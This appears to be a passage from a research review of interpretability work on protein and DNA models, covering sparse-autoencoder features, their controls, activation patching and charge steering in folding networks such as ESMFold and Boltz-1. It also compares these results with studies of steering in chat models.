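The 78% overlap between the features found in ESM-2 and ESM-3 makes it unlikely that most of these features are accidents of one network's training. It doesn't show that every protein language model would learn them, because the two models belong to the same family and both learned from natural proteins. A useful comparison would be the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starts. Parsan and colleagues warn that such autoencoders can learn different features even from identical data. If two autoencoders trained on ESM-2 shared only about 80% of their features, 78% between ESM-2 and ESM-3 would be close to the highest overlap to expect.

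## Whether the protein features pass controls and prove useful

A feature can match a Swiss-Prot label without reflecting anything the network has learned, because an autoencoder might find the same pattern in the amino acids themselves. A feature that does reflect learning may still not affect the network's predictions, or may add nothing to what biologists can already learn with existing tools.

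### Shuffled weights and untrained dictionaries

When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, the features they found matched no biological concepts, but hundreds of them each matched a single type of amino acid. Even a scrambled network gives each amino acid its own activations, and an autoencoder can pick these out. A feature for proline, like the one that helped Adams and colleagues' probe predict helices, is therefore weak evidence of learning, while a feature for a kinase's binding site is much better evidence. Simon and Zou tried fewer autoencoder settings on the shuffled network (6 per layer instead of 20), but this can hardly explain the difference between thousands of matches and none.

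In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) kept the trained network and used an untrained dictionary of features as the control. RumiFold is a chat model, Qwen3-8B, that they trained to predict protein structures from ESMC's activations. As it folds a protein, it stores activations for every amino acid, which it later uses to answer questions about the protein in English. The researchers trained autoencoders on these stored activations to learn dictionaries of 16,384 features. They labeled a feature only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

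Under this rule, 13.7% of the features qualified for a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary, so about one label in twelve could be luck. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain, but some are very specific. One detects the histidines that bind ubiquinone, with an F1 score of 0.96.

An autoencoder trained on the ESMC activations that RumiFold receives did better on this measure, with 21.3% of its features labelled. But RumiFold had dedicated features for 19 of 69 kinds of active site, compared with 7 in ESMC, and for 35 of 141 kinds of binding site, compared with 17 in ESMC. A network can therefore have a larger share of labelled features and still cover fewer concepts.

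Lu, Bau and Jin also replaced the stored activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and RumiFold's F1 score for answers about protein function fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. The dictionary as a whole therefore keeps most of the information RumiFold uses for these answers. They did not remove or add any single feature, so although the labels did better than chance, they have not been tested by intervention.

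### Predicting function from a few measurements

A biologist trying to improve a protein may be able to measure only a few dozen variants. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, tested whether autoencoder features improve predictions from so little data. They took six experiments in which other researchers had measured thousands of mutants or more. For each experiment, they trained ESM-2 further on sequences related to the protein and fitted an autoencoder with 4,096 features. They then averaged each feature over the whole protein and fitted a linear probe using 8 to 384 measured variants. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to ESM-2's raw activations and to its output.

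The features beat the ESM-2 baselines in 58% of the tests, but usually by a small margin. With 24 variants chosen at random, the rank correlation between predicted and measured function averaged 0.42 for the features and 0.39 for the raw activations. With 384 variants, the averages were 0.67 and 0.66. The clearest gain was for green fluorescent protein, where the features reached 0.38 with 24 variants and the raw activations reached 0.26. Even there, the probe on ESM-2's output did better than both, at 0.43.

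With plenty of labels, ordinary features can do clearly worse than raw activations. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) used the largest ESM-2 to predict Gene Ontology terms, with a dataset of 77,647 labelled proteins. The best of three ordinary types of autoencoder reached an Fmax (the highest F-score at any cut-off) of 0.444, while a linear probe on the raw activations reached 0.537. An autoencoder loses some information that a probe with thousands of examples could have used. With only 24 examples, losing it may do little harm, or even help, because the probe has fewer coincidences to fit.

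### Harmful variants and missing labels

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses features to study why some mutations damage a protein. The researchers matched features with labels such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". They then counted the positions where each mutation pushed a labelled feature below its normal activation. Mutants with higher counts had lost more function in laboratory assays, even though the researchers had not used assay results to build the features. In five assays of kinases, the losses were concentrated in subdomain IX, a region where damage was already known to impair these enzymes.

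Protein language models already predict the effects of mutations well, so the features are useful mainly if they explain those effects. The result for subdomain IX is encouraging because it points to a particular part of the enzyme. But a harmful mutation probably disturbs many activations, so the explanation is convincing only if labelled features track the damage better than unlabelled ones.

Simon and Zou used features to find missing annotations in Swiss-Prot. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a metal-binding motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated this feature had the Nudix label, and the InterPro database lists a Nudix motif for the exception. A feature for another enzyme domain, peptidase S1, also led to a protein whose label was missing from Swiss-Prot but present elsewhere. A third feature may mark where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar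 compound and magnesium, but nobody has tested this yet.

These cases show that some apparent false positives are correct, so the precision scores based on Swiss-Prot are somewhat too low. However, other tools had already found the two confirmed motifs, and a few selected examples can't show how often an unexpected activation is a discovery.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, did check every case in a similar problem. They tested DNA models on finding prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. At least two models flagged each of 305 regions outside the known prophages. On manual review, 22 were likely viral and 92 were possibly viral. Most of the other 191 showed only a weak viral signal or were other kinds of mobile DNA. An autoencoder's features might do better or worse than the classifiers that flagged these regions, but the finding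 that only 7% were likely viral is a reason for caution about hand-picked discoveries.

### The prophage feature in Evo 2

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues also tested a single feature from Evo 2, one of the largest DNA models, on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. Evo 2's developers had trained an autoencoder on the model and reported that this feature was associated with prophages.

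In some genomes the feature was active cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active where there was no prophage. After smoothing the signal and merging nearby regions, the researchers scored the feature with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature averaged 0.636, while a small neural network trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. The best conventional tool, geNomad, scored 0.11 higher still.

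A result of 0.636 is good for one feature from an autoencoder trained without labels. The classifier did slightly better, but it needed labelled viral and bacterial sequences. A biologist with geNomad still has no practical reason to use either. Results from the clean genomes alone would also have made the feature look much better than it is.

### Steering the sequences a network generates

Simon and Zou steered the features for glycines at every third position, which made glycine more likely at a hidden position three places away. They included the right kind of control by repeating the experiment with the three features that best detect glycine in general, and again with three arbitrary features.

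The general glycine features are nearly perfect detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.995, but they raised the probability of glycine only at the position where the researchers changed them. The arbitrary features also affected the hidden position less than the periodic ones did. In a longer sequence, the periodic features' influence extended over several repeats and faded at about the fifth hidden position. The features therefore behaved as expected from their names, and a researcher who selected features by their F1 score for glycine would have picked the wrong ones. However, the experiment covered only a few short sequences, and glycine repeats are about the simplest pattern a protein can have.

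Tsui and colleagues used steering to design better proteins. They took the features with the largest weights in a probe fitted to 24 measured variants, multiplied their activations, and let ESM-2 produce a new sequence with at most five mutations. They compared the results with designs optimised using ESM-2's raw activations or output, and with random mutations. By their count, steering produced the best variant in five of the six experiments.

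For five experiments, another trained network estimated how well the designs would work. The sixth is the best test because it had laboratory measurements for every combination of mutations at four positions. In it, the best steered design scored 3.89, and the best design from each ESM-2 baseline scored 1.69. But the best random mutant scored 3.61, so steering beat the baselines by so much mostly because they did badly. Steering's lead over random mutation is clearer on average, since steered designs averaged 0.67 and random mutants 0.33.

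Part of that lead may come from ESM-2 itself, because steered sequences pass through a network that favours plausible proteins, while randomly mutated sequences do not. Steering with random features would separate the network's effect from that of the chosen features, as it did in the glycine experiment.

Steering with several features at once is also difficult. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a protein language model to generate disordered regions. For each of eight functions, they found the 30 features most over-represented in human sequences with that function, then added all 30 feature directions to the activations while the model generated new sequences.

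The steered sequences activated 24% of the target features on average, barely more than the 21% in natural sequences with the same functions. Stronger steering made the sequences repetitive. The researchers also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the share of target features each sequence activated and penalizing an unusual length or amino-acid mix. This raised the average to 90%.

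The new sequences also scored as more functional on other prediction programs. For regions that belong in the nuclear pore, the channel into the cell's nucleus, the average score was 0.84 after reinforcement learning, 0.33 with steering and 0.42 for natural sequences. Comparisons with scrambled sequences of the same amino acids showed that the order mattered for four of the six cell locations studied. However, no laboratory has tested the designs, and the score might be twice that of natural proteins partly because the sequences fall outside the range of the predictor's training data.

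The reward came from a frozen copy of the original model, so reinforcement learning was in effect a search for sequences that activate the features. The 90% result therefore suggests that the features detect patterns associated with the functions, but it doesn't show that the original model uses those features to generate sequences. The weak steering results are more relevant evidence for that.

Lu, Bau and Jin measured the side effects of steering RumiFold. For each of five functions, they subtracted the model's average activations for proteins without the function from the average for proteins with it, and added the difference to proteins that lacked the function. This required no autoencoder. RumiFold then wrote that the protein had the function in 76% of cases for RNA binding, 46% for calcium binding and only 9% for ATP binding. Random directions of the same size never had this effect.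 The steering was effective but far from precise, because RumiFold still listed only 14% to 57% of the functions it had listed before, compared with 84% to 89% under a random direction.

### Entangled features and a supervised remedy

Liu, Lei and colleagues attribute this sort of imprecision to semantic entanglement in ordinary autoencoders, where one feature often mixes several biological concepts. A researcher who steers with a feature for zinc binding might then change something unrelated as well.

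Their remedy, ProtSAE, reserves some features for named concepts and leaves the rest free. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{annot}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_{\text{axiom}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}} .$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is large when the reserved features fail to predict a protein's known labels. The third penalises violations of logical relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another. The method also forces a reserved feature to be active whenever its concept is predicted, because otherwise the autoencoder tends to reconstruct the activations from the free features without using the reserved ones.

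ProtSAE reached an Fmax of 0.579 on Gene Ontology terms, above both the ordinary autoencoders (0.444) and the linear probe (0.537). The probe had a larger area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.522 against ProtSAE's 0.487. One variation on the method supports the complaint about entanglement. When the researchers let the reconstruction error adjust the directions of the named features, reconstruction improved slightly but the features became much worse at predicting their concepts. This suggests that the directions that best reconstruct ESM-2's activations differ from those that match named biological concepts.

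The remedy removes much of the reason for using an autoencoder. A feature trained to predict a label is close to being a probe, so we should expect it to predict that label better than a feature trained without labels. It also can't reveal a concept that nobody has labelled. Only the free features can do that, and they may still be entangled.

The steering results for ProtSAE are promising but less well controlled than Simon and Zou's. Liu, Lei and colleagues hid half of the amino acids in seven proteins and had ESM-2 fill them in with and without a named feature raised. They then compared the predicted shapes with those of natural proteins that have the concept the feature is named for, and found that steering brought the shapes closer. They did not test other features for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from any change that pushes ESM-2 towards more natural proteins.

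### Feature dictionaries for language models

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and Ameisen and colleagues built a related dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Despite this scale, these methods have had mixed results in practice.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reviews the main criticisms of sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on sparse features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that steering with features worked less well than prompting the model or steering with the difference between two averages. Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related task.

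When labels are plentiful, raw activations work better than features in protein models, as they do in language models. Probes on raw activations beat ordinary features for Gene Ontology terms, and a classifier on raw activations beat the prophage feature. Tsui and colleagues did find small gains from features when they had few measurements, whereas features didn't help language-model probes even when data were scarce.

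The two fields seem to differ more in how trained features compare with random baselines. Chanin reports that Korznikov and colleagues found that random features match trained ones on three common tests for language models: predicting a feature's activity from a written description, classifying text with a few features, and changing the output by editing features. In RumiFold, the share of labelled features was twelve times as high in a trained dictionary as in an untrained one.

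We can't yet conclude that protein features are more real than language-model features, because the tests differed. A probe that can choose the best few from thousands of random features will often find some that work. Lu, Bau and Jin instead required each labelled feature to beat an untrained dictionary at detecting its concept. Their test might also favour trained features in a language model, but it would need labels for thousands of concepts. Biologists have compiled such labels for proteins, but nobody has done so for ordinary text.

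Chanin's study casts doubt on the scores used to compare autoencoders for language models. He examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, trained for example on texts in which every doctor is male. Researchers remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In another, targeted probe perturbation, they remove the features that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and check that the classifiers for other categories still work.

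Chanin tested whether a high score means a good autoencoder by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on these activations and added a perfect one made from the true features. On spurious correlation removal, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At some settings, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.64). On a real language model, scores on both tests could fall as an autoencoder was trained more. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

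The other four held up better but had trouble telling similar autoencoders apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starts each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those measured only reconstruction. The most reliable test of interpretability was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual five. Real improvements in autoencoders for language models could therefore go unnoticed, and some published improvements may be noise.

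Chanin also cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same language model with different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. The 78% overlap between ESM-2 and ESM-3, two different protein language models, looks high by comparison, although the studies may have used different standards for calling two features the same.

### Dead features in protein and language models

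Most comparisons between the two fields involve different methods and scores. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) make a rare direct comparison in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders with the same design and size on language, vision, protein and DNA models and counted the dead features, which never become active on any input. An autoencoder with many dead features can represent fewer concepts than its size suggests.

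With identical settings, almost no autoencoder features died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's later structure predictor. The researchers could train an autoencoder without dead features on every language model they tried, but on many protein and vision models, even the best settings left most features dead.

The cause is a large constant offset in the activations. Write $\mu$ for the average activation vector and $w_i$ for the weights with which the encoder reads feature $i$. Before training has adjusted any constants, the feature's input is

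$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

Only the second term depends on the protein or text. Suppose one activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. If a feature's weight on the large activation is −0.01, that activation contributes −10 on every input, and the others are very unlikely to raise the total above zero. The ReLU then keeps the feature at zero, so the feature gets no training signal to change its weights.

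Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert \sigma \rVert$, where $\mu$ is the offset and $\sigma$ is the typical variation between inputs. They derive that, for 100,000 inputs, the ReLU silences a share of about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of the features from the start, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is practically zero when $\gamma$ is 1, but 39% when $\gamma$ is 15, which is roughly its value for AlphaFold 3. The TopK rule silences many more features, because those that benefit from the offset take the available places on every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features silenced by the ReLU and 0.89 with the share silenced by TopK.

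Subtracting the average before training cut the share of features dead at the start from 83% to almost none on ESM-3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold 3. It also improved the remaining features. On ESM-3, a dictionary of 2,048 features trained this way captured 100 of 187 Swiss-Prot concepts, while one four times the size trained without the subtraction captured 73. The number of concepts found in a protein model can therefore depend heavily on a single preprocessing step.

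Centring worked on the main test layer of every model except Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. Four directions contain 99% of the variation in Evo 1's activations, so most features never rank high enough to be active, even after centring. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varies equally removed the remaining dead features.

By this measure, protein models were harder to work with than language models, but the difficulty came from fitting the autoencoder and had little to do with what the networks represent. The difficulty also varied as much within one network as between fields. In ESM-3, more than 80% of features were dead in the early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones.

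## Causal experiments inside protein-folding networks

Patching doesn't need a dictionary, so dead features don't affect it. Lu and colleagues used patching to find where three folding networks (ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1) determine whether a stretch of protein becomes a helix or a beta hairpin. In a hairpin, two strands line up side by side, so the network must relate amino acids that aren't neighbours in the chain.

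### The two tracks

The trunk's two tracks differ greatly in size. For a protein of 200 amino acids, the sequence track holds 200 lists of activations, while the pairwise track, with one list for every pair, holds 40,000. ESMFold passes information from the sequence track to the pairwise track by computing

$$\phi_{ij} = [\,u_i \odot v_j \,;\; u_i - v_j\,],$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are linear functions of the activations for amino acids $i$ and $j$. The first half multiplies them entry by entry, and the second half subtracts them. The product is useful for something like charge. If one entry is +1 for a positive amino acid and −1 for a negative one, the product is −1 for opposite charges and +1 for equal ones.

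Information also flows back from the pairwise track to the sequence track, where it adjusts the attention between amino acids. ESMFold and OpenFold pass information in both directions in each of their 48 blocks. Boltz-1 passes it from the sequence track to the pairwise track only in a preliminary module, which Lu and colleagues count as blocks 0 to 3.

### Turning a helix into a hairpin

Lu and colleagues took 100 helical proteins and 100 with hairpins as targets. For each helix or hairpin in a target, they sampled ten donor proteins with the other shape and copied the donor's activations into a region of 15 to 20 amino acids. This gave about 10,000 trials. They checked the results with DSSP, a program that labels helices and strands from coordinates. When they patched both tracks in every block, about 40% of the trials produced the donor's shape.

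Patching ESM-2, the protein language model that feeds ESMFold, rarely produced a hairpin, although several of ESM-2's features represent helices. Even replacing the target's amino acids with the donor's produced a hairpin less often than patching the trunk did. The surrounding protein probably favours the original shape, and patching every block of the trunk overrides that influence.

The researchers patched one track in one block at a time to find out when each track matters. The table counts only hairpins in plausible structures, meaning structures for which a design program could find amino-acid sequences predicted to fold that way.

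| Network | Sequence track: effective blocks | Best success rate | Pairwise track: effective blocks | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0–6 | 35% | 19–42 | 22% |
| OpenFold | 0–7 | 34% | 18–43 | 24% |
| Boltz-1 | 0–3 | 7% | 3–47 | 33% |

These rates come from the roughly 4,000 pairs of proteins in which patching every block had worked, but selecting those pairs changes the early-stage rates little. Before the plausibility filter, the best early sequence patch in ESMFold succeeded in 40% of the selected pairs and 36.8% of all pairs, so it must have worked in about a third of the pairs where patching every block had failed. One likely reason is that patching every block damages the structure more. Only 63% of the resulting ESMFold structures were free of clashing atoms, compared with 80% after a single-block patch and 93% with no patch.

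The evidence for the early stage is strong. After a sequence patch in block 0, ESMFold's pairwise track came to resemble the donor's within about ten blocks. Disabling the route from the sequence track to the pairwise track during those blocks prevented the change. Ablating the route for 15 blocks almost eliminated the hairpins when the ablation started anywhere from block 0 to block 7, but had no effect when it started after block 12.

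The late stage is harder to interpret. Early pairwise patches in ESMFold may fail because the pairwise track holds no useful geometry yet, or because the sequence track keeps writing to the pairwise track and erases the patch. Results from Boltz-1 support the second explanation, since its sequence track stops writing after block 3 and pairwise patches work through almost the whole trunk. Boltz-1 therefore has the same order of events as the other two networks but no distinct late stage, and its sequence patches rarely work.

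The method also works for parts of a protein that are far apart in the chain. Lu and colleagues patched pairs of segments separated by a median of 132 amino acids. Pairwise patches brought the segments into contact in 46% to 73% of cases, depending on the network, while random changes of the same size did so in 6% to 9%. When the donor's segments weren't in contact, the patch never created a contact and pushed the segments further apart. If the patch merely made the protein collapse, it would have pulled the segments together with either donor.

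### Steering charge and distance

Patching replaces everything in a region, so it can't show which property matters. For charge, Lu and colleagues computed a direction from the average sequence activations of positive amino acids (lysine, arginine and histidine) and negative ones (aspartate and glutamate):

$$v_{\text{charge}} = \frac{\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}}{\lVert \bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-} \rVert}.$$

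The activations came from 200 proteins that contain helices but no strands, so the direction could not accidentally encode hairpin geometry.

The researchers then chose two helices joined by a turn. They added $\alpha v_{\text{charge}}$ to the activations of every amino acid in the first helix and subtracted it in the second, without changing the amino acids. In natural hairpins, opposite charges on facing strands help hold the shape together. Across about 500 cases per network, this steering produced hairpins in up to 20% of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8% in Boltz-1, and it worked best in the early blocks. Random directions, matched for size and variance and applied at the same positions, typically peaked at 0.2% or less, and 95% of them stayed below 1%.

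Steering both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Steering helices towards opposite charges drew them closer together. This is better evidence than the 20% result, because the same direction attracts or repels depending on how the researchers apply it, and the distance changes smoothly with the strength of the steering. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may still include other properties that correlate with charge.

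In the late blocks, a linear probe on the pairwise track can predict the distance between two amino acids with an $r^2$ of about 0.9. Steering along the probe's direction to bring the strands together produced hairpins in 16% to 18% of cases. Steering the other way increased the targeted distances by 10.9 ångströms on average, compared with 0.2 for a random direction.

A probe that identifies a feature well may not provide a direction that steers the model toward it. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for helices, strands and coils (irregular stretches) to Boltz-1's sequence track. Adding the helix direction raised the share of amino acids in helices by 3.9 percentage points, and adding the coil direction raised the share in coils by 6.1 points. The strand probe identified strands well, with an F1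 score of 0.78, but adding its direction didn't noticeably increase the share in strands at any of the 13 layers tested.

Boltz-1's design may explain this, because strands depend on pairing and a change to the sequence track at these layers can't reach the pairwise track. Jedryszek and colleagues haven't tested this explanation by steering the pairwise track themselves, but it fits the finding that steering distances in that track produced hairpins. Removing the helix or coil direction changed the predicted structures by at most 0.4 points. Other directions may carry the same information, so this doesn't show that Boltz-1 can predict structures without that information.

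### Moving activations between networks

Lu and colleagues also tested whether one network can use another's activations. They fitted a linear map between two networks' pairwise tracks, using matching pairs of amino acids and no information about which patches had worked. They then patched the converted activations into the receiving network. The best success rates ranged from 20% to 75% of what the receiving network achieved with its own activations, and averaged 40%. Transfer into ESMFold worked best, and transfer into Boltz-1 worked worst.

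Transfer worked better at the end of the trunk. When the researchers fed one network's final pairwise activations into another's structure module, 65% to 78% of the hairpins remained.

The protein 1d20 shows why the choice of block matters. ESMFold predicts its experimental shape, while OpenFold and Boltz-1 both predict the same wrong one. When ESMFold's activations were put into OpenFold at any tested block up to 24, agreement with the experimental distances stayed near 0.54. From block 28 onwards, the same patch raised it to at least 0.98. After the earlier patches, OpenFold's middle blocks apparently turned the correct shape back into the wrong one.

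The partial transfer is good evidence that the networks represent geometry in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they independently learned how proteins fold, because all three were trained on experimental structures and have to produce the same kind of output.

### A circuit of named features in ESMFold

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, tried to describe more of ESMFold's trunk at once. They trained sparse autoencoders on both tracks at five of the 48 blocks, and a language model named the 8,567 features that were ever active. To link a feature $i$ in one block to a feature $j$ in a later one, they computed

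$$E_{ij} = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_j(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $z$ lists the earlier block's feature activations. The calculation raises all of them together from zero to their real values and adds up how strongly feature $j$ responds to feature $i$ along the way. If $z_i$ is 4 and the response is always 0.5, the link has a strength of 2.

The features divide between the tracks much as Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest. Of the features that clearly fit one category or the other, 91% in the pairwise track describe geometry, compared with 57% in the sequence track. About a third of the influence on pairwise features comes from the sequence track, while only about 6% of the influence on sequence features comes from the pairwise track.

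Liu and colleagues tested the links by ablating the earlier feature. In the sequence track, the later feature changed 1.42 times as much as it did under a control change of the same size that pointed equally towards the later feature. In the pairwise track, the ratio was 1.64. Against a control matched only for size, the sequence-track ratio was 56.6, so a study that used only this control could have reported a much larger effect. The links hold on average, but in the sequence track the control had at least as large an effect as the ablation in 38% of cases.

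The features also passed a version of the prediction test. A linear probe on the last block's features predicted how accurate ESMFold's structure would be at each amino acid of new proteins, with an $r^2$ of 0.60.

The researchers counted about 73% of the links as supported by known biochemistry. They counted 79% of links within a track as supported, 75% of links from the sequence track to the pairwise track, and 63% of links from the pairwise track to the sequence track. One supported link runs from a feature for leucine to a feature for amino acids that are far apart in the sequence but close together in the folded protein, since leucine tends to be buried in the protein's core. One rejected link runs from a feature for helix contacts to a feature for valine, which tends to disrupt helices.

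These judgments came from a fixed set of rules that compared the features' labels. For example, each amino acid has a list of keywords, and a link from glycine passes if the other label contains "turn", "loop" or "flex". Some of the rules are very lenient. A link from a "contact" feature to any of the specific kinds of pairwise feature (long-range contacts, strand pairing, helix packing or local turns) always passes. In other cases the rules are too strict, and a link fails only because nobody wrote a rule for it.

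The 73% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of links would pass if the labels were shuffled, and Liu and colleagues don't report this baseline. A 73% pass rate would be impressive if 30% of shuffled links passed, but it would mean little if 65% did.

### Shared features in Boltz-2

Liu and colleagues used separate dictionaries for the two tracks. PairSAE, the method of Migliorini and colleagues, learns one set of features for both, in a network called Boltz-2 that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. It first summarises each amino acid's part in the pairwise track, then combines that summary with the sequence activations to compute features $h_i$. It reconstructs the activations for a pair as

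$$\hat{z}_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} h_i + D^{\text{col}} h_j + b .$$

PairSAE reconstructs each pair of amino acids as a sum of one term for each position, which avoids a separate set of features for every pair but can't represent everything about a pair. If each position can hold either a positive or a negative amino acid, two of the four possible pairs have equal charges and two have opposite charges. The reconstructions of the equal-charge pairs always have the same total as those of the opposite-charge pairs, so no entry can be high for both opposite-charge pairs and low for both equal-charge pairs. ESMFold can make that distinction because it uses multiplication, so PairSAE may miss some of the pairwise chemistry that matters in charge steering.

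The autoencoder finds many known concepts. In the better of the two layers tested, 29.1% of the database concepts had a feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5 when Migliorini and colleagues counted recall by position, and 53.2% did when they counted it by complex. For neurons in the last layer of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the figures were 0.8% and 19.7%. This comparison sets one network's features against another's neurons, so it can't separate the effect of the network from that of the autoencoder.

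A model using 291 of the 16,384 features also explained just over half of the variance in Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly molecules bind. One feature was active in complexes with weak predicted binding. In the published examples, the small molecule sits away from the protein, so the feature may detect failed placements. The researchers did not change any features, so nobody knows whether Boltz-2 uses them.

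### What agreement with textbook biochemistry proves

Charge steering has the effects that electrical attraction and repulsion would have. This could be because the network learned something like the physics, or because it learned only that opposite charges often face each other in known hairpins. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) uses cases such as orbital mechanics to argue that models often predict well without having learned the real mechanism.

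A better test would use proteins for which the usual pattern is not enough. Lu and colleagues suggest proteins that change shape with their surroundings, such as influenza's hemagglutinin, whose response to acidity depends partly on particular histidines. Researchers could steer the charge of those histidines inside the network and compare the predicted change in shape with the measured one.

Agreement with biochemistry is also different from faithfulness to the network. A faithful account of how OpenFold handles 1d20 would have to include whatever leads it to predict the wrong shape, and a check against biochemistry might count that part as a mistake in the account. Since folding networks make errors, 100% agreement with textbook biochemistry would be a slight reason to doubt that a circuit is faithful.

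Interventions give more direct evidence, but they also depend on assumptions. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers often assume, without saying so, that patching doesn't activate a route the network normally leaves unused. Charge steering shows that ESMFold can use information about charge to produce a hairpin, but not how often charge determines whether it predicts a hairpin in ordinary use. Ordinary predictions do provide some evidence about the order of the stages. In 1,000 unaltered proteins, updates from the sequence track to the pairwise track peaked in block 1 or 2 of all three networks, and updates in the other direction peaked later.

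### How reliably steering works in chat models

Researchers often steer chat models with the same method as charge steering, subtracting one average from another. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to Llama-2-7B's chat version for 36 behaviours. They took one average over answers that showed a behaviour and the other over answers that didn't, then tested the steering on new multiple-choice questions. The average effect was in the intended direction for every way of constructing the prompts. But steering made the intended answer less likely in about a third of individual cases, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

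Steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the logit lens, the method Sandmann and colleagues adapted for Leela, also helps predict whether steering will work. Across five models, a score based on it had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well a concept could be steered.

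Results also vary between models and methods. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 language models, many of which showed no improvement or got worse. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed steering strength for each method. On questions about hallucination, steering with a difference of averages raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B's chat version from 58% to 84%, while steering with a direction from principal component analysis lowered it to 28%. Even the successful method lost part of its effect when the researchers changed the role instructions in the prompt.

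In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three newer chat models towards 67 behaviours and succeeded with 52, 52 and 47 of them. Each successful direction also changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some pairs of behaviours affected each other differently. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

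In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues got poor results from steering language models with autoencoder features. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), showing that such features steer almost as well as a light form of retraining when researchers use labelled examples to choose them. In Boltz-1, too, Jedryszek and colleagues could steer coils with a probe trained on labels but not with the best single autoencoder feature.

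A user can often get the same behaviour by asking for it. In the broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma-2 chat models. Some methods that change activations made the models express the requested concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these caused more side effects overall. In a test on the smaller model with English prompts, the strongest steering method raised the concept's score by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and prompting raised it by 0.96. But steering lowered the score for how well the answers addressed the question by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

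### Comparing the two kinds of steering

The success rates look much lower in folding networks, but the tests set very different standards.

| Test | What counts as success | Success rate | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge steering, Lu and colleagues | A hairpin replaces a helix | 8–20% of cases | Under 1% for 95% of random directions |
| Steering answers, Braun and colleagues | The intended answer becomes more likely by any amount | About 67% of cases | 50% if the changes were random |
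| Steering behaviours, Ong and colleagues | The behaviour's average score rises reliably | 70–78% of behaviours | Average change of about 0.007 points |

Forming a new hairpin is a much larger change than making an answer slightly more likely. Charge steering in ESMFold also beats chance by more than steering individual answers in Llama does. But researchers have steered only a handful of properties in folding networks, mostly ones they had good reason to expect would work. Even so, one of Jedryszek and colleagues' three directions failed. Ong and colleagues tried 67 behaviours and reported the failures.

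Both kinds of steering do damage. After charge steering, 72% of ESMFold's structures had an unbroken chain and 68% were free of clashes, while nearly all of its ordinary predictions met both standards. Boltz-1 produced fewer hairpins, but 95% of its chains were unbroken. Damage is harder to define in chat models because users may disagree about whether a change, such as a longer answer, is welcome.

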